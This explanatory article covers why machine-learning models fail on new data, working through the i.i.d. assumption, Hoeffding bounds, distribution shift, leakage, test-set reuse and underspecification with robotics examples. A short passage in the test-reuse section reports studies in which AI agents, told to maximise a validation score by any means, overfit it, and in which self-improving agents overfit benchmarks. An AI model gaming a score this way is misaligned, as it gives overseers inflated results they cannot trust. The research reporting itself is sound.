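# Why machine-learning models fail on test data, and whether the i.i.d. assumption holds in open-world robotics

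## What does the i.i.d. assumption promise about a trained model?

In machine learning, a program picks a rule from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. To build software that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect many images, mark the pedestrians in each, and run a program that searches a family of candidate rules for one that reproduces the marks. This rule is the model, and it is useful only if it also works on images that nobody has marked. Most of the theory about whether it will, and most testing practice, assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

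The i.i.d. assumption fits robots less well than it fits most software. A robot works in kitchens and streets that its builders never visited, and its movements change what its camera records next. We need evidence to tell how much this hurts a model's performance, and to interpret that evidence, we first need to state exactly what follows when the assumption holds.

### Loss, expected loss and the held-out test

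An example is a pair (x, y). In the pedestrian case, x is an image and y is the correct marking. The training set is the collection of pairs from which the program picks its model, h. A loss function measures how bad each error is. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but other losses are often more sensible. The university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs the full value of the house. Similarly, a robot can grip a glass too gently or crush it, and these errors may not be equally bad.

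The training distribution, p(x, y), gives the probability of each possible pair. The expected loss L(h) is the model's average loss over that distribution, or equivalently its long-run average over new pairs drawn from it. Under zero-one loss, this is the error rate. Engineers can't compute L(h) because p(x, y) is unknown. They can only average the loss over a finite sample, and the choice of sample matters a great deal.

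A model's error on its training set can be far lower than its error on new data. Seldin imagines a program that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The program learns from a sample of at most half the students and can choose any table that maps IDs to "even" or "odd". It will find a table that fits every student in the sample, but its predictions for the others will be no better than chance. Its training error is therefore zero, while its expected error over all students is at least a quarter. Setting some labelled pairs aside before training and scoring the finished model on them avoids this problem. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split into training and test sets as the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

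### Independent, and identically distributed

Two draws are independent if knowing one tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose a delivery robot drives for ten minutes on a rainy afternoon, recording 30 frames a second. It collects 18,000 images, all showing rainy conditions and each nearly a copy of the one before. If someone picked the afternoon at random from the whole year, each frame on its own has the same distribution as any other image from that year. The frames are then identically distributed but far from independent, so as evidence of how well the robot's vision works in general, they are worth closer to one example than to 18,000.

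Draws are identically distributed if all of them, including future ones, come from the same p(x, y). This condition fails when a robot arm that learned to wash up in a laboratory kitchen starts work in a home with different pots and pans. It fails even if the manufacturer picks the homes at random, so that they are independent of one another. According to Seldin, failures of independence and of identical distribution have different consequences. If the sample is dependent, the average loss may approach the expected loss more slowly than the theorems state, or not at all. If new data come from another distribution, the average loss estimates the wrong quantity. He also warns of feedback loops, as when a network operator predicts congestion and reroutes traffic in response, which makes the prediction false. Robots constantly produce such loops, which are the subject of a later section.

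In robotics, a policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure. Nearly every useful robot runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next observation. Engineers often train policies by imitation learning. They record a person performing the task and train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning is the simplest version of this. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built from a model already trained on images and text. They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and output robot actions.

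### The claim about well-engineered pipelines

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a position paper from a Stanford robotics laboratory, observes that well-engineered machine-learning pipelines (the whole procedure from collecting data to releasing a model) produce models that do well on test data drawn i.i.d. from the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues complain that this observation leads people to blame every failure at test time on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, in "a catch-all manner". People usually use the term loosely for inputs unlike the training data, and the paper notes that the field has no agreed definition of it.

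A single failure does not show that the data were not i.i.d., because a model that performs well on i.i.d. data does so only on average. A model with 98% accuracy gets one i.i.d. input in fifty wrong, even when the distribution has not changed. Sinha and colleagues therefore use a separate concept, functional uncertainty, for doubt about whether a particular model will be right on a particular input.

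A model is "well-engineered" if its engineers follow ordinary practice. They have enough training data for a model as flexible as theirs. They regularise, meaning that they restrict or penalise complicated rules so that the search does not settle on one that fits accidents of the sample. They compare designs on a validation set, separate from the training set, and leave the test set alone until the end. Seldin explains the last precaution with archers. A selector who gives each archer in a long line one trial shot, and sends the one with the best shot to the competition, will quite likely send a poor archer who got lucky. Similarly, when a team picks the design that scores best on a set of data, that score on average overstates how well the design will do on new data. This also applies to the test set if a team uses it to choose between models. A team that dislikes its first model's test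 score, tries a neural network instead and keeps whichever scores better needs fresh data for an unbiased estimate.

For many kinds of model, learning theory provides guarantees about performance on new data before any test, based on the size of the training set alone. For deep neural networks, these guarantees are close to useless in practice. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that they would require perhaps trillions of training examples, although such networks often do well after thousands. So the claim about well-engineered pipelines is based on experience. The theorem that practitioners rely on concerns the test they run after training.

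### What a test of a fixed model guarantees

Take a model h that is already final, and n test examples that played no part in choosing it. Write Zᵢ for the loss on example i: 1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right. Because h is fixed and the examples are i.i.d., the Zᵢ are i.i.d. too, like repeated flips of one bent coin whose chance of coming up 1 is L(h). The test error is the average of the Zᵢ, and its expected value is exactly L(h). What remains is how far the average can stray by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits this for any ε greater than zero:

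P( |test error − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Seldin's proof concerns the probability that the number of errors exceeds its expected value, nL(h), by at least nε.

1. For any positive number λ, the excess reaches nε exactly when e^(λ·excess) reaches e^(λnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a value a with probability at most m/a. So the chance in question is at most the mean of e^(λ·excess) divided by e^(λnε).
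2. The excess is the sum of n terms Zᵢ − L(h), so its exponential is a product of n factors. Because the draws are independent, the mean of this product equals the product of the means.
3. Each factor has a mean of at most e^(λ²/8), a fact about any quantity confined to a range of length 1. The whole bound is now e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).
4. The bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers a shortfall of errors, and adding the two cases gives the factor of 2.

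The proof uses independence at step 2 and fails without it. The conclusion itself can also be false without independence. If you flip a coin once, record the outcome as 0 or 1, and keep copying it into a list, the average of the list will be 0 or 1 however long the list gets.

Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ, the accepted risk of a misleading test, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 10,000 independent test examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes. With 100 rollouts, it is about 13.6 percentage points, so a policy that succeeds in 80 of them may have a true success rate anywhere from about 66% to 94%. Each rollout counts as one test because it yields a single success or failure, even though it contains hundreds of camera frames.

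| Independent tests | Margin for one model fixed in advance | Margin for the best of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±18.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±5.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.8 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many test examples. Other calculations scale the same way but give somewhat different numbers. For a margin of one percentage point, Dive into Deep Learning gives 10,000 examples using the normal approximation and about 15,000 using the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. The two-sided formula above gives about 18,400.

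Hoeffding's inequality is weak when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, because it ignores how little the outcomes then vary. An appendix to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a paper on testing language models, considers how to show that a model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. A test based on the Chernoff bound, a sharper inequality, needs fewer than 10,000 samples, whereas Hoeffding's formula would require more than five million. The 13.6-point margin is therefore cautious for a robot that should rarely fail, and a sharper inequality can reduce it.

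### The conditions attached

The model must be fixed before the test. If engineers run 20 candidate policies on the same test and keep the best, each candidate has its own 5% risk of a misleading score. In the worst case those risks add up to 100%, and the original margin guarantees nothing. Engineers can correct for this by allowing each of M candidates only a share δ/M of the total risk, which widens the margin to √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n). The right-hand column of the table shows the margin for 20 candidates. The increase is modest because M enters only through its logarithm. The correction works only if engineers count the candidates and if all of them existed before anybody looked at a score. When someone designs the second model after studying the first one's result, information about the test set has leaked into the design, and the worst cases in theory are much more severe. Dive into Deep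 Learning adds that those analyses may be too pessimistic about practice.

The guarantee also concerns average performance, which can hide poor performance on individual tasks. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot trained to maximise its mean performance over ten tasks, which ends up poor at sweeping because the gains on loading dishwashers outweighed the loss. In an invented example with two tasks, the robot succeeds 95% of the time at loading dishwashers and 55% at sweeping. Its average is 75% in a laboratory that tests both equally often, and a large enough test will confirm that figure to any precision. In a household that asks for sweeping nine times out of ten, its average is 59%. The "95% confidence" means that at least 19 in 20 test sets drawn the same way would give a result within the margin. It does not give the probability that the next rollout will succeed.

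Finally, the new data must come from the same distribution as the test data. The derivation covers only that distribution, so a larger test doesn't help if the new data come from a different one. Testing on a million independent daylight images would estimate a model's daylight accuracy to within 0.14 percentage points but leave its accuracy at night unknown. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, where its accuracy can change dramatically even though both are in English. Engineers have less control over this condition than over the other two, because it depends on what happens after testing.

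### How a distribution can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Different parts of p(x, y) can change, and it matters which one does. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the possible shifts with an imaginary drone that delivers parcels in a city.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of right answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, the drone's engineers train its vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. The standard correction is to reweight the old examples, giving more weight to kinds that are more common under the new conditions than the old, so that their weighted average loss estimates the new expected loss. This works if the old data contain at least some examples of every kind that the new conditions produce,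 but not if they contain no night images.

In a label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the appearance of things within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. This happens when engineers take a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. Suppose the detector finds 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 5% of the image patches that contain none. If pedestrians appear in 5% of patches, it misses 5 pedestrians in every thousand patches. If they appear in 20%, it misses 20, even though its ability to tell a person from a lamp post is unchanged. The share of alarms that are correct also rises, from about 49% in the first country to about 82% in the second.

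A concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to answers, so that the same x now goes with a different y. The drone has a learned model that predicts its motion from its current state and the command to its propellers. As the actuators wear out, the same command in the same state produces a different motion, and the predictions become dangerously wrong. This shift is harder to notice than nightfall because the inputs may look exactly as they did before. The old data also now contain wrong answers. Wear is gradual, but a concept can also change suddenly, for instance when an important factor that no sensor measures changes between training and use.

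Most real cases don't fit neatly into one of the three definitions. The move from day to night is a covariate shift, but it also includes some concept shift, because the right answer for the same input can change. In the daytime data, an almost black patch of image was perhaps a shadow with nobody in it, while at night somebody may be standing there. Calling all of this "OOD" hides the distinctions that any remedy depends on.

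### The open world

Sinha and colleagues are mainly concerned with robots in the open world, where nobody can list or control the objects, people and events in advance. In *AI in Open Worlds*, a talk at the IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, Dietterich (2024) depicts the open world as a set of regions. The largest is the possible universe, which contains everything that could happen and is presumably unbounded. Within it are the known universe, which is what the designer is aware of, and the modelled universe, which is what the system's features can represent. Another region is the task, the set of situations the system must handle to do its job.

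In closed-world design, engineers assume that the task is fully described. They fix the operating conditions, list the known hazards, add a safety margin around each, and optimise performance within those limits. Dietterich calls the resulting system "robust yet fragile" because it is safe against the listed hazards but vulnerable to any others. His examples of unlisted hazards include a Onewheel, a single-wheeled electric board, appearing in front of an automated car, and changes in the vehicle itself, such as a flat tyre or a loss of power steering.

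The mathematics still holds. One can always assume a distribution over everything that a given robot will ever encounter. But the theorem requires test examples drawn from that distribution, and nobody can draw them before the events happen. Engineers draw examples from the places they can reach and the objects they thought to buy, so the guarantee covers only those places and objects.

A classifier can be accurate on its test data and still be unusable in the field, as Dietterich's project on stream insects shows. Identifying the insects in a stream helps assess its health, so entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the team trained a classifier that reached about 90% accuracy on them. That figure was a fair measure of accuracy on those groups, but a sample from an actual stream may contain any of some 1,200 freshwater species in the United States, out of roughly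 76,000 worldwide, along with leaves and rubbish. The classifier assigns everything in the sample to one of its 54 groups. In 2011 the team estimated how well it could separate unfamiliar insects from the 54 groups and found an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, one in five unfamiliar specimens was accepted as familiar and one in five familiar specimens was rejected. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until somebody solved this problem.

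He is more hopeful about foundation models, which are very large models trained on as much data as possible. VLAs inherit much from them. He describes their modelled universe as nearly matching the known one. A Onewheel would still be novel to such a model, but the model should at least have features that distinguish the Onewheel from everything familiar. He warns that what these models have learned may be unreliable.

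## How can a model fail when test and training data share a distribution?

A robot's model can fail on inputs from the same distribution as its training data. Sometimes its test score was correct, but the model does badly on a kind of input too rare to affect the average much. In other cases the score was too high because the test examples were less independent of the model than they looked. More data of the rare kind may fix the first problem, but the second requires a better test, and until engineers have one they can't tell how good the model is.

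### Rare inputs and functional uncertainty

Sinha and colleagues use functional uncertainty to define a model's domain of competence, the inputs on which its individual predictions deserve confidence. They point out that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when the test and training distributions are identical, because a finite training set represents those inputs poorly. In 10,000 independent training images, a situation that occurs once in 5,000 draws appears twice on average, and there is a 14% chance that it doesn't appear at all. The model's answer for that situation then has almost no effect on the training loss, so training can produce almost any answer.

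A model's competence also depends on what its predictions are used for. Sinha and colleagues suggest measuring it, where possible, by how well the robot performs its task, such as how well their hypothetical drone lands. A 20-centimetre error in the drone's height estimate is harmless at cruising altitude but may break the drone at touchdown.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on only 20% of images in which a low sun shines straight into the lens, and on about 99.4% of all others. If the glare images make up 0.5% of the distribution, the detector's overall accuracy is 99%. A test of 10,000 independent images contains about 50 with glare. The detector gets about 40 of them wrong, along with about 60 of the other 9,950, so it scores about 99%, which matches its true accuracy. Improving the detector until it handled glare as well as ordinary light would raise the score by about 0.4 points,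 well within the 1.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test of this size.

Sorting the 100 errors by lighting would reveal the problem, since 40% of them come from the 0.5% of images with glare. But someone has to think of checking the lighting, and the test set has to be large enough. Fifty glare images give a margin of error of about 19 points, which is enough to show that the detector performs badly in glare but not to measure how badly. A test set of only 100 independent images has a 61% chance of containing no glare.

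Now the company installs the detector at a west-facing loading bay, where 30% of the images have glare. Its accuracy there is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 99.4%, or about 76%. This is a distribution shift, because the mix of inputs has changed, but the detector's accuracy in each kind of light is the same as before. It was already failing in glare when the i.i.d. assumption held.

The average can mislead even at the original site, because glare comes in stretches. If the camera runs all year, 0.5% of its time is about 44 hours, spread over many short periods when the sun is low. During those periods the detector is wrong on four images out of five. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about weather, noting that engineers train a car's vision model on shuffled images from many trips, but that any one trip will probably have only one kind of weather. A later section covers how a robot might detect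 such inputs while it works.

### Leakage between training and test data

The 99% in this example was a sound estimate, but leakage produces misleading scores. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and answers that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or processed. The test score is usually too high because this relationship is absent from the distribution the researchers want to make claims about.

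Video makes it easy to put near-copies of test images in the training set by accident. If an engineer shuffles the 18,000 frames that the delivery robot recorded on one rainy afternoon and puts a random fifth of them in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a nearly identical image in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. A program that stored the training images and copied the answer from the closest one would score close to 100% on this test, but could be useless in the next street.

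Deleting exact duplicates does not remove all leakage between training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports leakage in most visual datasets and finds that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. To measure leakage in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting data-centre hardware by sight, its builders computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and grouped images whose fingerprints differed from a central image's in at most six bits. Under a random split, 75% of the test images had a group mate in the training set, but this fell to zero when the builders assigned each group entirely to the training set or the test set.

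Leakage can raise test scores substantially. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a method that detects leakage by adding leaked images to a split and measuring how much the scores rise. Adding them to a clean split of driving images in two steps raised an object detector's scores by more than 12% at each step. On splits that already leaked, adding more never raised the scores by more than 5%. The method indicated leakage in a split of KITTI, a well-known set of driving images, even though the split contained no duplicates. Keeping all images from a recorded sequence on the same side of the split prevents this kind of overlap.

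Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of sciences that use machine-learning scores as evidence found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields in its latest count, from May 2024. The counts come from reviews that had already found errors, so the total is a lower bound and doesn't give the share of all papers affected. In one review of satellite imaging, all 17 papers had training and test samples that were not independent. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

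Researchers claimed that their model could predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but the training and test sets contained different images of the same patients. A similar situation is common in robotics, where engineers claim that a policy works in new homes but test it in the homes where they recorded the demonstrations. Even if the test frames come from different days and look quite different from the training frames, the policy can do well by having learned where each household keeps its cups.

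Industry has no settled routine for catching data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. The machine-learning engineers saw leakage as a problem with how data is split, while the design and verification engineers saw it as a question of whether the data covered the right scenarios. The engineers usually noticed leakage because a result looked odd, and seldom through a dedicated tool. Ten interviews at one company can't show how common the problem is, but all ten engineers worked on systems where an inflated score has safety consequences.

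### Using one test set many times

A test set can also lose its independence if designers keep adjusting their models in response to its scores, even when no image leaks between the training and test sets. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) builds on an attack by Blum and Hardt that is an extreme case of such adjustment.

A simple version uses a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips and learns the score of each. By luck, most score a little above or below 50%. The contestant reverses every list that scored below 50%, so nearly all the lists now beat chance, by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The contestant then answers each question by majority vote across the lists, which combines their small advantages. The resulting list scores about 79% on the test but would score 50% on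 new questions, an error of 29 points. If the contestant had fixed 1,001 lists in advance, the corrected margin for 1,001 candidates would have been 7.3 points. That correction fails here because the contestant built the last list from the scores of the others.

Researchers don't develop vision models by guessing at random, so the attack doesn't show how much ordinary reuse of a test set inflates scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten. Researchers had tuned models against both for almost ten years. The team rebuilt both test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to select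 those that showed a given class. They then chose ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies, meaning the share of workers who selected each image, matched those of the original test images.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and the model with the best original ImageNet score went from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models, however, hardly changed. Recht and colleagues split the difference between old and new error into three parts:

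old test error − new test error = (old test error − L_old) + (L_old − L_new) + (L_new − new test error)

L_old and L_new are the model's expected losses on the distributions behind the two test sets. The first bracket includes any effect of overusing the old test set, the middle one is the effect of distribution shift, and the last is sampling error, at most about one point for 10,000 images at 95% confidence. Separating overuse from shift requires scores from a series of models. Later models came after more years of tuning on the old test set, so if overuse explained the drop, their gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with 1.7.

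Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to a distribution shift, and they showed that a small change in procedure could produce one. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, with higher selection frequencies than the matched set. Average accuracy was 3 percentage points below the original on one and 2 points above it on the other, compared with 12 points below on the matched set. They conceded that overuse of the original test set might still have lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same amount, which they could not detect by comparing models. To rule that out, they would have needed fresh data from exactly the old distribution.

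Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then traced most of the shift to the matching step. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency depends partly on chance. The original ImageNet images had already been selected for clarity and the new Flickr candidates had not, so a candidate's high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance. They compare this to matching fair coins to double-headed ones by flipping each ten times. A few fair coins will come up heads every time and appear to match. When the team showed each image to 40 workers, the selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images matched to them. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The first team had carefully followed a documented recipe and still ended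 up with a different distribution. A robotics laboratory that furnishes a second test kitchen "like the first" has far less control over the distribution than that team had.

Kaggle competitions supplied the missing fresh data, because organisers keep a secret test set from the same distribution for the final ranking. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a follow-up study of about a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) concludes from the Kaggle and ImageNet results that overfitting from reusing test sets was, surprisingly, not the main problem.

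More recent experiments mostly agree. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting from the search itself in about 60% of searches for hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the best of every 30, once by validation score and once by test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score gave no advantage in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods chose the same model. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way, though a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one that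 was not.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The margin for M candidates also applies when M is the number of possible short descriptions of a model, provided the set of descriptions is fixed before anyone sees the test data. If a few words can specify a successful design, it can't contain much information about individual test examples. The researchers had an AI agent improve models against a validation set, then gave a second agent the training data and a model description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). The second agent largely reproduced the results. When they instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored over 10% better on validation than on fresh data. Those gains disappeared when another agent worked from only a short description.

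This reassurance applies mostly when people follow a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi show that it weakens when a benchmark reports many criteria, because far more submissions then count as the best at something, and each of those reveals a little about the test set. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker finished first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials with feedback across tasks, compared with 49% with a single overall score. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and the paper doesn't establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. No team can run that many evaluations on a physical robot, though it could in simulation. Automated development makes large numbers of evaluations more likely, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found that self-improving agents overfit when they simply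 kept the candidate with the best benchmark score.

Every rollout on a physical robot is a new event, but teams reuse the same test objects and rooms. If engineers keep adjusting a policy until it handles their five test mugs, its success rate on those mugs is weak evidence of how well it will handle a sixth.

### Choosing how to split robot data

Robot recordings are nested. Frames belong to episodes (recorded attempts at a task), and each episode involves particular objects in a particular building. Engineers can split the data into training and test sets by any of these units, and their choice determines what the test score measures.

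| Unit kept whole in the split | What test and training data still share | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Nearly everything, including the moments just before and after | Can the model fill gaps in recordings it was trained on? |
| Episode | Objects and rooms | Will it work in the same place with the same things? |
| Object | Rooms | Can it handle a new object in a familiar place? |
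| Building | Perhaps some objects | Will it work in a new building? |

Splitting data by frame is almost never useful, because robots don't need to fill gaps in old recordings. The other splits all have legitimate uses. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence. If a robot will only ever work in one warehouse, its engineers should test it on new episodes from that warehouse, recorded after the training period because the claim is about future performance. If the manufacturer wants to sell the robot to other warehouses, the same test provides little evidence of how it will perform there.

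A split that is fair for one task can leak for another. nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving sequences from Boston and Singapore, separates training from test data by time. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains that this works for detecting vehicles, because the same car is unlikely to be in the same position later. But researchers also use nuScenes for online mapping, in which a model draws the lanes and kerbs around the car from its sensors, and lanes and kerbs don't move. About 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample, so a model can score well by recognising the place and recalling its map. When the paper separated the data by location instead, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 100. Some conclusions about which designs worked best also changed.

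The researchers split the data geographically in two ways. One holds out neighbourhoods within the training cities, and the other holds out whole cities or districts. The second is harder and closer to what a company needs to know before it expands, but its results depend heavily on which places are held out. The researchers therefore recommend rotating the held-out places and averaging the results.

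Robot datasets have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose a team has recorded 200 episodes in each of ten buildings, with 300 frames per episode, and sets aside a fifth of the data for testing. Splitting by frame gives 120,000 test frames and a margin of 0.4 percentage points if the frames are wrongly treated as independent. But those frames come from buildings the model was trained on, so they don't show how well it would work in a new one. Splitting by building leaves 400 test episodes from only two buildings. Since trials in the same building tend to succeed or fail together, these are much weaker evidence than 400 independent trials. Rotating the held-out buildings makes better use of the data, but the estimate still depends on only ten buildings.

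Test data can leak into training even when the split is careful. If engineers enlarge a dataset with altered copies of its images, they have to keep each copy on the same side of the split as its original. Two homes may contain the same kettle, so testing in a new building does not guarantee new objects. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* found overlaps between separate datasets as well as within them. VLAs start from models already trained on images that others collected, so a clean split of the robot's own recordings can't establish that the test objects were absent from that earlier training.

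## Why do models with equal test scores diverge when conditions change?

Suppose two pedestrian detectors are both right 95% of the time on a large set of i.i.d. test images, with no leakage of any kind. That result applies only to the distribution the test images came from. In another city, one detector may keep its accuracy while the other loses most of it.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) distinguishes two causes of such losses. Sometimes the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use a feature that will be missing or misleading after deployment. In other cases, many different models fit the training distribution equally well, and training produces one of them for reasons unrelated to the task.

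### Structural failure and underspecification

Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion that they suspect is cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues on a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on these ink marks. The ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is incidental to the task. To help with diagnosis, the network must classify lesions that nobody has marked yet.

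Using the ink is correct by the i.i.d. standard. Suppose doctors mark 90% of cancerous lesions and 10% of harmless ones, the two kinds are equally common, and no model can exceed 85% accuracy from the skin alone. A model that uses only the ink is right 90% of the time, so it beats every model that ignores the ink. Without the marks, it classifies every lesion as harmless and misses every cancer. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. More images of the same kind would not help, because the doctors may have used information that the image does not contain.

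Many perception tasks have no such conflict, because the relevant part of the image is enough to give the right answer. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A model can label these photographs by the shape of the object or by the background, and both rules do well on held-out photographs. Only the shape rule works for a bird in a street. Nothing in the data shows that the engineers want the shape rule, and relying on colour could make more sense for other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs.

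A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a robot arm might be trained on 200 demonstrations of fetching a mug that is always red and always to the left of the sink. It could learn a policy of reaching for the mug's shape, for anything red, or for whatever is left of the sink, and any of these policies would succeed in every held-out episode from that kitchen. The policy that reaches for red would fail if the mug were blue, as would the one that reaches left of the sink if the mug were on the right.

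Retraining helps distinguish structural failure from underspecification. If the failure is structural, retrained models should all have the same defect, because the same feature improves all their scores. If the pipeline is underspecified, they score equally on the held-out test but differ elsewhere. The remedies also differ. Removing the ink from the skin images lowers i.i.d. accuracy, so a team that selects models by held-out score will keep choosing models that rely on the ink. An underspecified pipeline may be able to produce a good model without lowering held-out accuracy, but the team needs other information to identify it.

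Outside knowledge can help, as Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate-cancer patients. Doctors expect that survival will not improve as the cancer's stage gets worse, other things being equal. A small neural network and a model built from decision trees, trained on the same data, both violated this expectation in very different ways. The team asked clinicians which features should have such a one-way effect and built the answers into the tree model's training, after which the model followed these rules without losing performance.

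### The formal definition and an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues start from a family of models, F, and the expected loss of each model f on the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

The set F* contains the models in F that the pipeline could return and whose expected loss, called L(h) in earlier sections, is close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many models. This does no harm if they all behave alike wherever the engineers use them. If they don't, a pipeline that compares models only by i.i.d. loss has no basis for selecting the ones that work, so the model it returns depends on details such as the random numbers used to start training.

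The effect already appears in a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknown quantities. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The transmission rate is β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately.

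Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. A disease with a transmission rate β of 0.2 per day and an infectious period D of ten days fits this growth, because 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1. So does a disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2, because 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. The two epidemics diverge once susceptible people become scarcer. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, where βD is the number of people an early case infects. This peak is about 15% for the first disease, where βD is 2, and about 1.5% for the second, where βD is 1.2.

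D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so their fitted model had the right form. They varied the initial guess for D and obtained fits that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

The paper finds the same effect in linear models of real data. The team built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from the genetic data of a mostly British population. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each predictor could use a different variant from each group without losing accuracy. The predictors' errors varied far more on people from outside that population. A predictor's rank on the British test was only weakly related to its rank on the other test, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 means the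 same order and 0 means no relation.

### Fifty networks with different random seeds

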